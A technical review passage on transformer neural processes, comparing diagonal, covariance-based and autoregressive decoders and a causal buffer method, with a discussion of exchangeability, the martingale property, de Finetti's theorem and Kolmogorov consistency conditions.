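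The problem also arises outside Gaussian processes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives an example with two forecasters and a coin. One believes the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. The other believes it always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it is always heads. Both give a probability of 1/3 for tails on any single toss, so no test on single tosses can tell them apart. But the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

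A flood, for example, may depend on rain staying above some level for many days. Markou, Requeima and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Gaussian Neural Processes for Regression* that independent predictions make such runs look far too unlikely. If each of seven days has a 30% chance of heavy rain, the chance of heavy rain on all seven is 0.02% if the days are independent and 30% if they always go together.

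*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that predictions with the best possible log loss on single outcomes can lead to decisions no better than random guesses, and that minimising the joint log loss avoids this. But a factorised prediction works just as well for someone who needs a single value, or who compares options by their separate means and variances.

### Three decoders

Nguyen and Grover built three versions of the TNP, which differ mainly in how they turn the network's final vectors into a distribution over the target outputs.

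TNP-D (D for diagonal) makes a factorised prediction. A single pass yields one mean and one variance for each target.

TNP-ND (non-diagonal) outputs one Gaussian over all the targets together, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A network can't simply output any numbers it likes for $\Sigma$, because some matrices would give a negative variance to some combination of the targets. The usual solution is a Cholesky factor, a lower triangular matrix $L$ with positive entries on its diagonal. The product $\Sigma=LL^\top$ is then always a valid covariance matrix. For $n$ targets, $L$ has $n(n+1)/2$ entries, which is 1,275 for 50 targets, and $n$ changes from task to task. TNP-ND therefore has an extra set of attention layers that produces a short vector $h_i$ for each target, with 20 entries in the experiments. The dot products of these vectors fill $L$, and the entries above the diagonal become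 zero. With two targets,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}h_1^\top h_1&0\\ h_2^\top h_1&h_2^\top h_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under this formula, TNP-ND is not exactly target-equivariant, although Nguyen and Grover state that it is. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have length 1 and that their dot product is 0.6. The product $LL^\top$ then gives the first target a variance of 1 and the second a variance of $0.6^2+1=1.36$. Swapping the targets also swaps the vectors, so the larger variance goes to the other input. The order of the targets therefore affects the prediction unless training happens to remove the effect. In an appendix, Nguyen and Grover tested an alternative that does not have this problem, $\Sigma=\exp(D)+AA^\top$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix and $A$ has one row for each target.

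TNP-A (autoregressive) is the version with the full sequence and mask described earlier. It predicts each target from the context and the earlier targets, so it can represent dependence between targets without a covariance matrix. The prediction at each step is a single Gaussian, but the joint distribution need not be Gaussian, because the mean and variance at a later step can depend nonlinearly on the earlier values.

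### Averaging over target orders

TNP-A's one-step predictions can imply different joint distributions for different target orders, unlike those of a Gaussian process. In the running example, the exact successive variances multiply to $0.632\times0.151=0.095$ if the target at $x=1$ comes first and to $0.895\times0.107=0.095$ if the one at $x=1.5$ does. If a network outputs 0.120 in place of 0.107 but gets the other three variances right, the second product becomes 0.107 instead of 0.095, and the two orders describe different joint distributions. A low training loss makes such errors small on average but doesn't remove them.

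Nguyen and Grover's average over all target orders removes the disagreement, because changing the original order only rearranges the terms of the average. In practice, they use a random sample of orders, which only approximates the full average.

The number of orders needed depends on how much the density varies between them. If the standard deviation across orders is half the mean, an average over 128 random orders is typically off by about 4%. The variation can be much larger with long target lists, because small differences in log density add up over the steps. If two orders give log densities of −100 and −105, for example, the log of their average density is −100.7, so the second order contributes almost nothing. A few orders with high densities can therefore dominate the average, and a small sample may miss them.

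The averaged prediction also scores at least as high as a randomly chosen order does on average, because the log of an average density is at least as high as the average of the log densities. Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* that, when the true distribution does not depend on order, averaging over all orders never increases the KL divergence from the model's joint distribution to the true one.

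Drawing samples is easier than computing densities. Picking a new random order for each sampled function gives exact samples from the distribution averaged over all orders, with no extra computation. Only the density computed for a given set of outputs is approximate.

Even with the full average, adding a target to the list can change the predictions for the others, because their values now sometimes depend on a value sampled at the new input. This is inconsistent with a true joint distribution, in which adding a target leaves the other predictions unchanged.

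### The 2022 experiments

Nguyen and Grover compared the three versions with earlier neural processes, including some with attention. For curves, they trained every model on functions from Gaussian processes with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the smooth kernel of the running example. They tested each model on 48,000 new functions of this kind and on equally many from two kernels absent from training: the Matérn 5/2 kernel, which gives rougher functions, and a periodic one. For images, the models predicted the missing pixels of 32 × 32 pictures from 3 to 196 known ones. Except in the last row, the table shows log-likelihoods, where higher is better.

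| Test | Best earlier model | TNP-D | TNP-ND | TNP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 0.82 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Matérn 5/2 kernel | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Periodic kernel | −0.96 | −3.53 | −4.13 | −2.26 |
| Faces | 3.09 | 3.89 | 5.48 | 5.82 |
| Handwriting, classes seen in training | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Handwriting, new classes | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| Wheel bandit, regret (lower is better) | 19.17 | 3.87 | 5.11 | 5.54 |

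On the RBF functions, TNP-A scores 0.24 nats higher than TNP-D, although its single-point predictions are no better. Its root-mean-square error is 0.178 against 0.177 for TNP-D, and its calibration error is 0.045 against 0.043. The gain therefore seems to come from modelling dependence between points. The pattern is stronger on the faces, where TNP-A scores 1.93 nats higher despite a slightly larger pixel error. This is plausible, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

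All three TNPs and the earlier models with attention did badly on periodic functions. The earlier models with attention scored between −3.09 and −7.61, while the earlier models without attention scored between −0.96 and −1.40. All the models had similar errors in their predicted means, at 0.65 to 0.70, so the difference must lie mainly in the variances. The attention models were probably too confident about functions unlike any in their training.

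The wheel bandit tests decisions. At each of 2,000 steps, an agent is at some position in a disc and chooses one of five options. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The others give about 1.0, except in an outer ring, where one of them gives about 50. Which one depends on the position. The agent chooses the option with the highest predicted mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, a rule known as upper confidence bound. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option, on a scale where random choice scores 100.

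TNP-D had the lowest average regret, even though it had the lowest likelihood of the three on faces and RBF curves. The decision rule helps explain this, because it uses only separate means and standard deviations and so does not benefit directly from a joint prediction. The ranking is not firm, because TNP-A had lower regret than TNP-D when the ring was thinnest (6.13 against 9.56), and its results varied a lot between runs.

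In the Bayesian optimisation tests, each model guided the search for the best input of an unknown function, using the same rule. In one dimension, the TNPs beat the earlier models on all three kernels, including the periodic one, on which the TNPs' likelihoods had been very poor. Nguyen and Grover conclude that likelihood on prediction tasks may be a poor guide for choosing a model to use in making decisions. On six standard test functions in two and three dimensions, TNP-ND beat the earlier models on five and TNP-D on four.

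Joint prediction was slower than separate prediction. Predicting 1,000 batches of 16 tasks took 2.75 seconds with TNP-D, 4.05 seconds with TNP-ND and 337 seconds with TNP-A, which generates its targets one at a time. TNP-D and TNP-A took almost the same time to train.

The 337 seconds may be due more to the implementation than to TNP-A's design. TNP-A's context tokens never attend to targets, so a program can encode the context once and reuse the result. In a 2026 test by Mortimer and colleagues on temperature prediction from a fixed context, TNP-A took less than a quarter of the time that TNP-D took to make joint predictions by the method described next.

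### Running a factorised model one point at a time

A model trained only to make separate predictions can also make joint ones. Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues (2023), in *Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes*, do this without changing the model or its training. They predict the first target, sample a value from that prediction, add the new pair to the context, and repeat for the next target. This procedure can also help to separate ignorance from noise. To compute the joint log-density of known outputs, they add the true values to the context instead of sampled ones and sum the one-step log-likelihoods.

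In the running example, an ideal TNP-D would predict a mean of 0.607 and a variance of 0.632 at $x=1$. If the value drawn there is 1.2 and is added to the context as a second point, the prediction at $x=1.5$ has a mean of 0.97 and a variance of 0.151. These are the exact conditional values, so the two draws have the correct correlation of 0.91, although the network never outputs a covariance.

Bruinsma and colleagues prove that this can work better than predicting a covariance. They compare two ideal models with unlimited data and capacity. The first makes separate Gaussian predictions with the correct means and variances, and is run one point at a time. The second outputs a single joint Gaussian with the correct means and covariances. The first is always at least as close to the true distribution in KL divergence. The proof uses the chain rule to split the divergence into one term per step.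 At each step, the first model predicts the Gaussian with the true conditional mean and variance, and no other Gaussian is closer to the true conditional distribution. The second model's prediction for that step is also Gaussian, so it cannot be closer.

The advantage appears when the true distribution is not Gaussian. In the earlier example, the value was equally likely to be near −1 or near 1. Suppose the whole function stays at one of these levels. The first prediction is still a Gaussian with mean 0, which fits badly. But if the first draw is 0.8, the updated context clearly indicates the upper level, and the next prediction has a mean close to 1 and a variance close to 0.1. Later values therefore cluster correctly around the two levels, and only the first few have the wrong distribution.

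Most of Bruinsma and colleagues' experiments used a convolutional neural process instead of a transformer. On functions from a Gaussian process, the network's separate predictions fell short of the exact joint distribution by 0.41 nats per target. The exact Gaussian process with its correlations removed fell short by 0.40, so nearly all of the network's shortfall came from the missing dependence. Running the same network one point at a time reduced the shortfall to 0.01. On sawtooth functions, which are far from Gaussian, this change raised the log-likelihood from 2.38 to 3.60, while a model with a learned covariance reached 2.62 and one that needed more computation reached 2.16. For cloud cover over Antarctica, it raised the log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.88, but the mean absolute error stayed at 13.01 percentage points.

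Mortimer and colleagues report that the method also raises TNP-D's log-likelihood on Gaussian process curves, from 0.431 to 0.767. TNP-A, which was trained to make joint predictions, scores only 0.004 higher, so that training seems to add little here.

Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the predictions now depend on the order and number of targets. This happens even if the network is perfectly invariant to the order of its context. Its prediction for a third point is then the same whichever of the first two points entered the context first, but the probability of the first value times that of the second given the first need not equal the product in the reverse order. Markou and colleagues had already noted that neural processes generally violate this equality, which is a form of Bayes' rule.

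The loop can also push the model outside its training range, because every draw makes the context larger. With 50 or 100 targets, the convolutional model's samples looked well calibrated in either random or left-to-right order. With 200 or more, the samples became biased as the density of points reached or exceeded the highest in training, though less so in random order. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore recommend a new random order for every sample, which also spreads the poor early predictions over different inputs. *PriorGuide* (2025) likewise reports that random order was the most robust choice for a related transformer.

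Sampled values include measurement noise, so the sampled curves are jagged even when the underlying function is smooth. To get a smooth curve, Bruinsma and colleagues add a full set of noisy draws to the context and take the model's predicted mean as the function. They show that an exact predictive mean at a point converges to the function's value as the number of draws near that point grows.

Finally, the method is slow. With a bidirectional context mask, the model has to encode the whole context again at every step. Predicting $K$ targets from $N$ context points therefore takes computation of order $K(N+K)^2$. Predicting the targets in blocks would save time, but the points within a block would again be independent. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) avoids looping over the targets by generating them all together, starting from noise and moving them gradually towards a sample.

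### The causal buffer

Hassan and colleagues keep the one-by-one predictions but encode the context only once. New points go into a separate list, the buffer, and four rules control attention:

- The model encodes the context once, stores the result and never changes it.
- A buffer token attends only to the context and to earlier buffer tokens.
- No information flows from the buffer or the targets back into the context.
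- A target attends to the context and to the buffer tokens available at that step, but not to other targets.

Only the buffer has a causal mask. The context points still attend to one another in both directions, so context invariance holds for them. The number of attention operations falls to order $N^2+NK+K^2$, where the terms correspond to encoding the context, reading from it and handling the buffer. With 1,024 context points and 16 targets, this is about 1.07 million operations, compared with 17.3 million for repeated encoding.

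The reduction is larger for many samples from one context, because they can share the stored encoding. For $B$ samples the count is $N^2+B(NK+K^2)$. With 256 samples in the same example, the count falls from 4.4 billion to 5.3 million, a factor of more than 800.

These rules are similar to those of TNP-A's mask, and the main difference is in training. TNP-A enters every target twice, once with its output and once as a padded token. Hassan and colleagues use a short buffer alongside a larger set of separate targets. Half of these targets attend only to the context, and the other half also attend to a random number of buffer points. This trains one network to predict with and without a buffer, and each training step is 4 to 12 times as fast as TNP-A's. With an empty buffer, the model works as an ordinary TNP-D.

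In timing tests by Hassan and colleagues, with 16 targets and 256 samples, their method drew samples 3 to 20 times as fast as TNP-A or TNP-D run one point at a time. This large gain is still far below the factor of 800 because counts of attention operations leave out most of the other work, including moving data in memory. Peak memory use with 1,024 context points was 6 to 7 times lower. The comparison seems fair, since the team first made the competing programs 3 to 10 times faster than their public versions.

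The accuracy tests covered synthetic functions and electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity, each with 16 targets. The scores are log-likelihoods per target.

| Test | TNP-D, separate | TNP-ND | TNP-A | TNP-D, one at a time | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian processes | 2.22 | 0.80 | 2.24 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Sawtooth functions | 0.94 | −0.43 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| EEG, filling gaps | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
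| EEG, forecasting | −0.74 | −0.04 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

The buffer scores close to repeated encoding on the first three tests but is 0.22 nats worse on EEG forecasting. Re-encoding the context after every four targets closes this gap, with a score of 1.17.

TNP-ND does much worse here than in 2022 and falls below separate predictions on both synthetic tests. TNP-D still reached 2.13 on the Gaussian processes with a single Gaussian for each value, so the ability of every other model in the table to output a mixture of 20 doesn't mainly explain the gap. TNP-ND's score on the Gaussian processes rose to 2.27 with 128 targets. Its Cholesky construction may be partly responsible, because each target's variance includes a term for every target listed before it, so the predictions could be sensitive to the number of targets.

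The limits of separate predictions are clearest when comparing scientific models. Hassan and colleagues compared how well two theories of perception explained the responses of 15 people who had located sounds and lights. The standard measure is the log marginal likelihood, the log of the joint probability that a theory gives to all the data, here 400 responses at a time. Separate predictions from TNP-D and TNP-ND gave values that differed from a reference estimate by 87 and 209 nats. Running TNP-D one point at a time reduced its error to 3.1 nats, and the buffer's error was 3.6. Yet on ordinary prediction of 16 responses from the same experiment, separate and one-by-one predictions scored almost the same, at −2.77 and −2.76 per response.

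Hassan and colleagues also added the buffer to TabICL, a transformer for tables, which they trained from scratch on 10.24 million synthetic datasets. Given 16 rows of household electricity data, the model scored −2.87 when it forecast the next 32 values separately, −0.97 with repeated encoding and −1.00 with the buffer. Joint prediction matters less when the context already determines most of the function. When the model filled gaps in weather data, joint prediction raised the score from 0.10 to 0.64 with 16 context rows, but with 1,024 rows separate and joint prediction both scored 2.01.

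The joint density still depends on the order of the points in the buffer, because each point attends only to earlier ones. It also depends on whether a point is in the context or the buffer, because the network processes the two differently. For long target lists, the model can move the buffer's points into the context once the buffer is full. This restores context invariance for those points but requires encoding the whole context again.

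Like Nguyen and Grover, Hassan and colleagues average over random orders, using 128 for the accuracy results above. Using a single order takes less computation but will give a lower score on average. For EEG forecasting with 16 targets, replacing the average with time order alone lowered the buffer's score from 0.85 to 0.76, and that of TNP-D with repeated encoding from 1.07 to 0.85. Averaging would raise the score even if all orders were equally good, so these results do not show that time order is a bad choice.

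## What it takes for order not to matter

A transformer with a bidirectional context mask makes the same prediction for every order of its context points, but the joint probability it gives to several outputs can still depend on their order. Mittal and colleagues argue that earlier researchers designed masks to make predictions independent of context order and wrongly assumed that joint probabilities would then be independent of order too. Only order-independent joint probabilities make a model's predictions equivalent to Bayesian inference.

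The definitions are simplest without inputs, so suppose for now that a task is a sequence of outcomes such as coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Four properties are easy to mix up:

- Context invariance is about a single prediction. Reordering the outcomes already observed does not change the probability of the next one.
- Exchangeability is about whole sequences. Every ordering of the same outcomes has the same joint probability, so 110, 101 and 011 are equally likely.
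- The martingale property is about how predictions change. The current prediction equals the average of the model's next predictions over its own simulated next outcome.
- The Kolmogorov conditions are about several points of a function at once. Predictions for different sets of points must fit together as parts of one joint distribution.

With $C$ for the outcomes observed so far, the martingale property is

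$$\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid C)\,p(y\mid C,y')=p(y\mid C).$$

For example, suppose a forecaster gives rain on Sunday a 30% chance but expects to give it 50% on average after seeing Friday's weather. One of those numbers must be wrong. The left-hand side of the equation is also the model's current probability for the outcome after next, so the next outcome and the one after it have the same distribution given the past. The same is true of all later outcomes, and statisticians call such a sequence conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.).

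### Three prediction rules

Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. The three orderings of two heads and one tail have probabilities

$$P(110)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14,\qquad P(101)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12,\qquad P(011)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12,$$

and each product is 1/12. This works for sequences of any length. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and so on, the heads contribute the numerators 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so do the tails. Changing the order only rearranges the numerators, so the joint probability is always $h!\,(n-h)!/(n+1)!$.

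Laplace's rule also has the martingale property. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the expected probability after the next toss is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$.

Mittal and colleagues construct a rule that is context invariant but not exchangeable. The first two outcomes are independent, and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The third is 0 with probability $(y_1+y_2)/2$. Swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ does not change this prediction, but reordering all three outcomes can change the probability of the sequence. The sequence 110 has probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23\cdot1=\tfrac49$, while 101 and 011 each have probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac19$.

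The same rule breaks the martingale property. After a first outcome of 1, it gives the second outcome a 1/3 chance of being 0, but it gives the third a 5/6 chance when averaged over the second.

A model can also have the martingale property and still make predictions that depend on the order of the data. Suppose a rule starts with a probability of heads of 1/2 and, after each toss, moves it halfway towards the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. This halfway rule has the martingale property because the average outcome it expects equals its current prediction, so the update leaves the prediction unchanged on average. But it gives recent tosses more weight, so its probability of heads is 3/8 after heads then tails, and 5/8 after tails then heads.

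| Rule | 110 | 101 | 011 | Context invariant | Martingale | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mittal and colleagues' rule | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | Yes | No | No |
| Halfway rule | 3/64 | 3/64 | 5/64 | No | Yes | No |

### Which property implies which

Exchangeability implies context invariance. The prediction for $y$ given $C$ is the joint probability of $C$ and $y$ divided by the joint probability of $C$, and neither depends on the order of $C$. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, because swapping the next two outcomes doesn't change their joint probability, so both have the same distribution given the past. The last two rows of the table show that neither of these weaker properties implies the other, so neither is enough for exchangeability.

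Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the exact requirement. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if two conditions hold at every step:

- The prediction for the next outcome does not depend on the order of the past.
- Given the past, the next two outcomes have the same joint probability in either order.

These conditions are enough because any reordering of a sequence can be built from swaps of neighbours, and each swap leaves the sequence's probability unchanged. The predictions before the two neighbours stay the same, the swap condition preserves the pair's joint probability, and context invariance preserves every later prediction.

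For two-valued outcomes, the swap condition is equivalent to the martingale property. The probability that the next two outcomes are 1 then 0 is the probability that the first is 1, minus the probability that both are 1. The probability that they are 0 then 1 is the probability that the second is 1, minus the probability that both are 1. These probabilities are equal exactly when the two outcomes are equally likely to be 1. So a model of coin tosses that has both context invariance and the martingale property is exchangeable.

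This is not true with three possible outcomes. Suppose the first outcome is A, B or C with equal probability. The second is always B after A, C after B, and A after C, and every later outcome repeats the second. The predictions depend only on which letters have appeared, so the rule is context invariant on every sequence it can generate. It also has the martingale property, since all later outcomes are certain and identical once the first is known. Yet the sequence AB has probability 1/3 and BA has probability 0. A context-invariant model can therefore pass a test of the martingale property even when its probabilities depend on order.

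Fortini and Petrone identify stationarity as the extra condition that makes a c.i.d. sequence exchangeable. A sequence is stationary if shifting it in time does not change its probabilities. The halfway rule is not stationary, because it gives two heads in a row a probability of 12/32 on the first two tosses and 13/32 on the second and third.

A c.i.d. sequence still becomes exchangeable in the limit, because its predictions converge as the sequence grows, but those predictions need not be sensible. Under the halfway rule, they can converge only to 0 or 1, because at any other value the next toss would move them again. Every long simulation from the rule therefore ends in almost all heads or almost all tails.

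### De Finetti's theorem

Exchangeability matters so much because of a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. If an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution $\Pi$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that every sequence of $n$ outcomes with $h$ ones has probability

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int_0^1\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\Pi(\theta).$$

In other words, the sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by drawing a coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, from $\Pi$ and then tossing that coin repeatedly. The distribution $\Pi$ acts as a prior, and $\theta$ is the long-run share of heads. For Laplace's rule, $\Pi$ is uniform. For other kinds of outcomes, a probability distribution over the outcomes takes the place of $\theta$.

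An exchangeable model therefore makes exact Bayesian predictions for some prior, even if nobody specified it. Its probability of heads on the next flip is the ratio of two such integrals, which is the average of $\theta$ under the posterior. Ye and Namkoong base their case for sequence models on this result. If a model is exchangeable, simulating a very long continuation of the data and recording its share of heads amounts to drawing $\theta$ from the posterior.

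The theorem does not guarantee that the prior is good. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 is exchangeable, but its prior puts all its weight on $\theta=1/2$, so it never learns anything from the tosses.

The theorem also requires the sequence to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Take an urn with one white and one black ball, and draw both without replacement. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. Two whites have probability 0. For a mixture of coins, that probability is the average of $\theta^2$, which is 0 only if $\theta$ is always 0. But two blacks also have probability 0, which requires $\theta$ always to be 1, so no prior satisfies both conditions.

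Drawing a white ball makes another white less likely, so the draws are negatively correlated. A mixture of coins cannot produce this, because a head is evidence for a larger $\theta$ and so makes further heads more likely or leaves their probability unchanged. With $n$ exchangeable outcomes, the correlation between any two cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$, or their sum would have a negative variance. This limit rises to zero as $n$ grows, so long exchangeable sequences can have only a slight negative correlation.

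In long sequences the difference is small. If half the balls in an urn of 100 are white, two draws without replacement are both white with probability 24.7%, compared with 25% with replacement. A transformer has a maximum context length, so the theorem can apply to it only approximately, but this probably matters much less than the order dependence that remains after training.

The martingale property alone gives much less information about the future than exchangeability does. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, consider four components that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failure rate is known to be 10%, all four fail with probability 0.0001. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, each component still has a 10% chance of failing, but all four fail with probability 0.00065. Both cases satisfy the martingale property, so this property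 and a model's current prediction are not enough to determine the probability it gives to a run of outcomes.

A transformer's full set of one-step predictions determines that probability through the chain rule. But passing a martingale test does not show that the probability is right. The test is attractive because it needs only the model's own predictions, and researchers have also applied it to language models.

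### What a bidirectional context mask leaves open

A bidirectional context mask without positional encodings satisfies the first of Fortini and Petrone's conditions exactly, but it does not enforce the swap condition. A network with such a mask could represent Mittal and colleagues' rule, which shows how badly the swap condition can still fail. The mask therefore does not guarantee Bayesian prediction in either the TNP or PFNs.

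*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) averages predictions over random orders of the context, which approximately satisfies context invariance. This does not close the gap either, because averaging would not change Mittal and colleagues' rule, whose predictions are already the same for every order.

Training does push a model towards exchangeability. The log loss is lowest at the true posterior predictive distribution, which is exchangeable whenever the points of each training task are. A bound from Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, makes this more precise. They derive it for two columns of a table, but the argument works for any two approximations, $q_1$ and $q_2$, to the same true distribution $p$:

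$$\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)^2\le\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_2).$$

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be a transformer's joint predictions in two different orders. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $q_1$ and $q_2$ give to any event. If each prediction is within 0.0001 nats of the truth, no event's probability can differ between the orders by more than 1.4 percentage points. At 0.01 nats, the limit is 14 points. An accurate model is therefore nearly exchangeable, but only where it is accurate, and a model with a low average loss can still make large errors on unusual contexts.

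### The Kolmogorov conditions

With inputs, the model has to give a joint distribution for the outputs at any finite list of inputs. Kolmogorov's extension theorem gives the conditions under which all these distributions describe a single random function. Reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs and change nothing else, which is target equivariance. And dropping a point must leave the predictions for the others unchanged. For two targets, this marginalisation condition is

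$$p(y_1\mid x_1,C)=\int p(y_1,y_2\mid x_1,x_2,C)\,dy_2,$$

and the same must hold for longer lists.

In both conditions the context is fixed. Models that predict from many contexts raise a further question, which is whether their predictions before and after a new observation agree. Young therefore counts a conditioning condition alongside marginalisation. If $(x_*,y_*)$ is the new observation and $x_\dagger$ is a target, it requires

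$$p(y_\dagger\mid x_\dagger,C\cup\{(x_*,y_*)\})\,p(y_*\mid x_*,C)=p(y_*,y_\dagger\mid x_*,x_\dagger,C).$$

On the left, the model predicts the new observation, then predicts the target with that observation added to its context. On the right, it predicts both together from the original context.

The difference explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Markou and colleagues state that conditional neural processes correspond to valid stochastic processes, or random functions, while Young states that neural processes do not. Markou and colleagues hold the context fixed, as does *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) in stating the theorem. For any one context, a conditional neural process describes a valid random function. But the random functions for different contexts do not follow from one another by Bayes' rule, so no single Bayesian model produces them all. Markou and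 colleagues also warn against confusing context invariance with Kolmogorov's conditions.

Marginalisation and conditioning together imply the martingale property. If we integrate the conditioning equation over $y_*$, the left-hand side becomes the average of the next predictions and, by marginalisation, the right-hand side becomes the current prediction, $p(y_\dagger\mid x_\dagger,C)$. Conditioning and target equivariance together imply the swap condition, and adding context invariance makes the model exchangeable.

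### Which neural processes meet which condition

The main text of *Flow Matching Neural Processes* lists the TNP among the models that satisfy marginalisation, but the appendix explains that the autoregressive version, TNP-A, does not. The table follows the appendix, except for TNP-ND.

| Model | Target equivariance | Marginalisation | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
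| Conditional neural process, TNP-D | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latent neural process | Yes | Yes | No |
| TNP-ND | No | No | No |
| TNP-A | Only if averaged over all orders | No | No |
| Neural diffusion process | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flow matching neural process | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Models with factorised predictions satisfy marginalisation because removing one factor leaves the others unchanged. A latent neural process satisfies it because its predictions are independent given the latent variable. Both fail on conditioning, because they compute a new summary of the context when a point is added, and the resulting prediction need not match the old joint distribution conditioned on that point.

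*Flow Matching Neural Processes* says that the TNP's other versions also satisfy marginalisation, but the Cholesky formula for TNP-ND contradicts this. In the earlier example with two targets, the second target had a variance of 1.36. Removing the first target from the list while keeping the vector $h_2$ the same reduces that variance to 1.

TNP-A fails on marginalisation only for targets that later predictions depend on. Dropping the last target doesn't change the joint prediction for the others, because its predicted density integrates to 1.

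Running a factorised model one point at a time defines the joint distribution as the product of successive predictions, so that distribution now satisfies conditioning in the chosen order. But it no longer satisfies target equivariance or marginalisation over earlier points.

Neural diffusion processes take the opposite approach and model only joint distributions. They compute a conditional density by dividing the joint density of context and targets by the density of the context, so conditioning holds by construction. But every point attends to every other, so adding a target can change the predictions for the rest, and marginalisation fails.

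Without marginalisation, the division may also fail to produce a proper probability distribution. The ratio of the two densities integrates to 1 only if integrating the targets out of the joint density gives the separate density for the context.

It is unclear whether conditioning by construction reduces accuracy. Hamad and Rosenbaum, who developed the flow matching model, also trained a version on joint distributions alone and computed its conditional likelihoods by division. This version scored 1.73 on smooth Gaussian process curves and 2.54 on handwriting, compared with 1.69 and 2.50 for the usual version. These small gains may not be real, given the problem with the ratio. The joint-only version also needs another method to draw samples that fit the context.

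### Young's conditioning gap

A conditional neural process treats $y_*$ and $y_\dagger$ as independent, so it satisfies the conditioning equation only if the new point leaves its prediction for $y_\dagger$ unchanged. Young's gap, introduced earlier, is the KL divergence from the new prediction to the old one:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_\dagger\mid x_\dagger,C\cup\{(x_*,y_*)\})\,\big\|\,p(y_\dagger\mid x_\dagger,C)\big).$$

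The proof that it shrinks as $1/n^2$ is short when the decoder is linear. Let $r_C$ be the average of the encoder's vectors for the $n$ context points, and let $h_*$ be its vector for the new point. The new average is $(n\,r_C+h_*)/(n+1)$, so the summary changes by $(h_*-r_C)/(n+1)$. If the predicted mean is $W^\top r_C$, where $W$ can depend on the target input, and the variance is a constant $\sigma^2$, the gap is the squared change in the mean divided by $2\sigma^2$:

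$$\Delta=\frac{\|W^\top(h_*-r_C)\|^2}{2\sigma^2(n+1)^2}\le\frac{2B_W^2B_h^2}{\sigma^2(n+1)^2}.$$

The inequality assumes that $W$ stretches a vector by at most a factor of $B_W$ and that the encoder's vectors have length at most $B_h$, so any two of them differ by at most $2B_h$.

The bound is tight, because Young constructs a case that reaches it. In that case, the encoder maps positive outputs to $B_h$ and negative outputs to $-B_h$. All the context outputs are negative and the new one is positive, so the new point differs from the context as much as possible. The same rate holds for nonlinear decoders if the predicted mean and standard deviation change smoothly with the summary and the standard deviation cannot approach zero.

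In numerical tests with up to 300 context points, the worst-case gap for six nonlinear decoders also shrank roughly as $1/n^2$. Random contexts gave gaps well below the bound. These decoders were simple formulas rather than trained networks.

The bound is largest for small contexts, and Young concludes that the inconsistency is worst with fewer than ten context points, where people often use these models.

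### Does the gap measure inconsistency?

An exact Gaussian process satisfies every condition in this section, but it also changes its prediction when a point arrives. It would therefore score above zero, because $\Delta$ measures only the size of an update. In the running example, observing a value of 1.2 at $x=1$ gives a gap of 0.71 nats for the target at $x=1.5$.

The gap averages 0.89 nats over the values that the Gaussian process predicts at $x=1$. A factorised prediction loses exactly the same amount on these two targets, because both numbers measure how much information one output carries about the other.

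Young concedes that a useful model needs a gap above zero, and correctly notes that the mechanisms differ, since a Gaussian process conditions a well-defined joint distribution while a conditional neural process recomputes its summary. But Young goes too far in describing the gap as the distance between the model's update and anything that valid conditioning could produce. An ideal factorised model with the correct mean and variance for every context would make the same update as the Gaussian process and have the same gap of 0.71 nats, yet its only error would be its earlier assumption of independence.

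The $1/n^2$ bound is only partly reassuring, because a single observation should sometimes change a prediction a lot, however large the context is. For a noiseless Gaussian process, the gap grows without limit as the new input approaches the target. A conditional neural process that satisfies Young's assumptions cannot respond this strongly once it has many context points, which may be one reason these models underfit.

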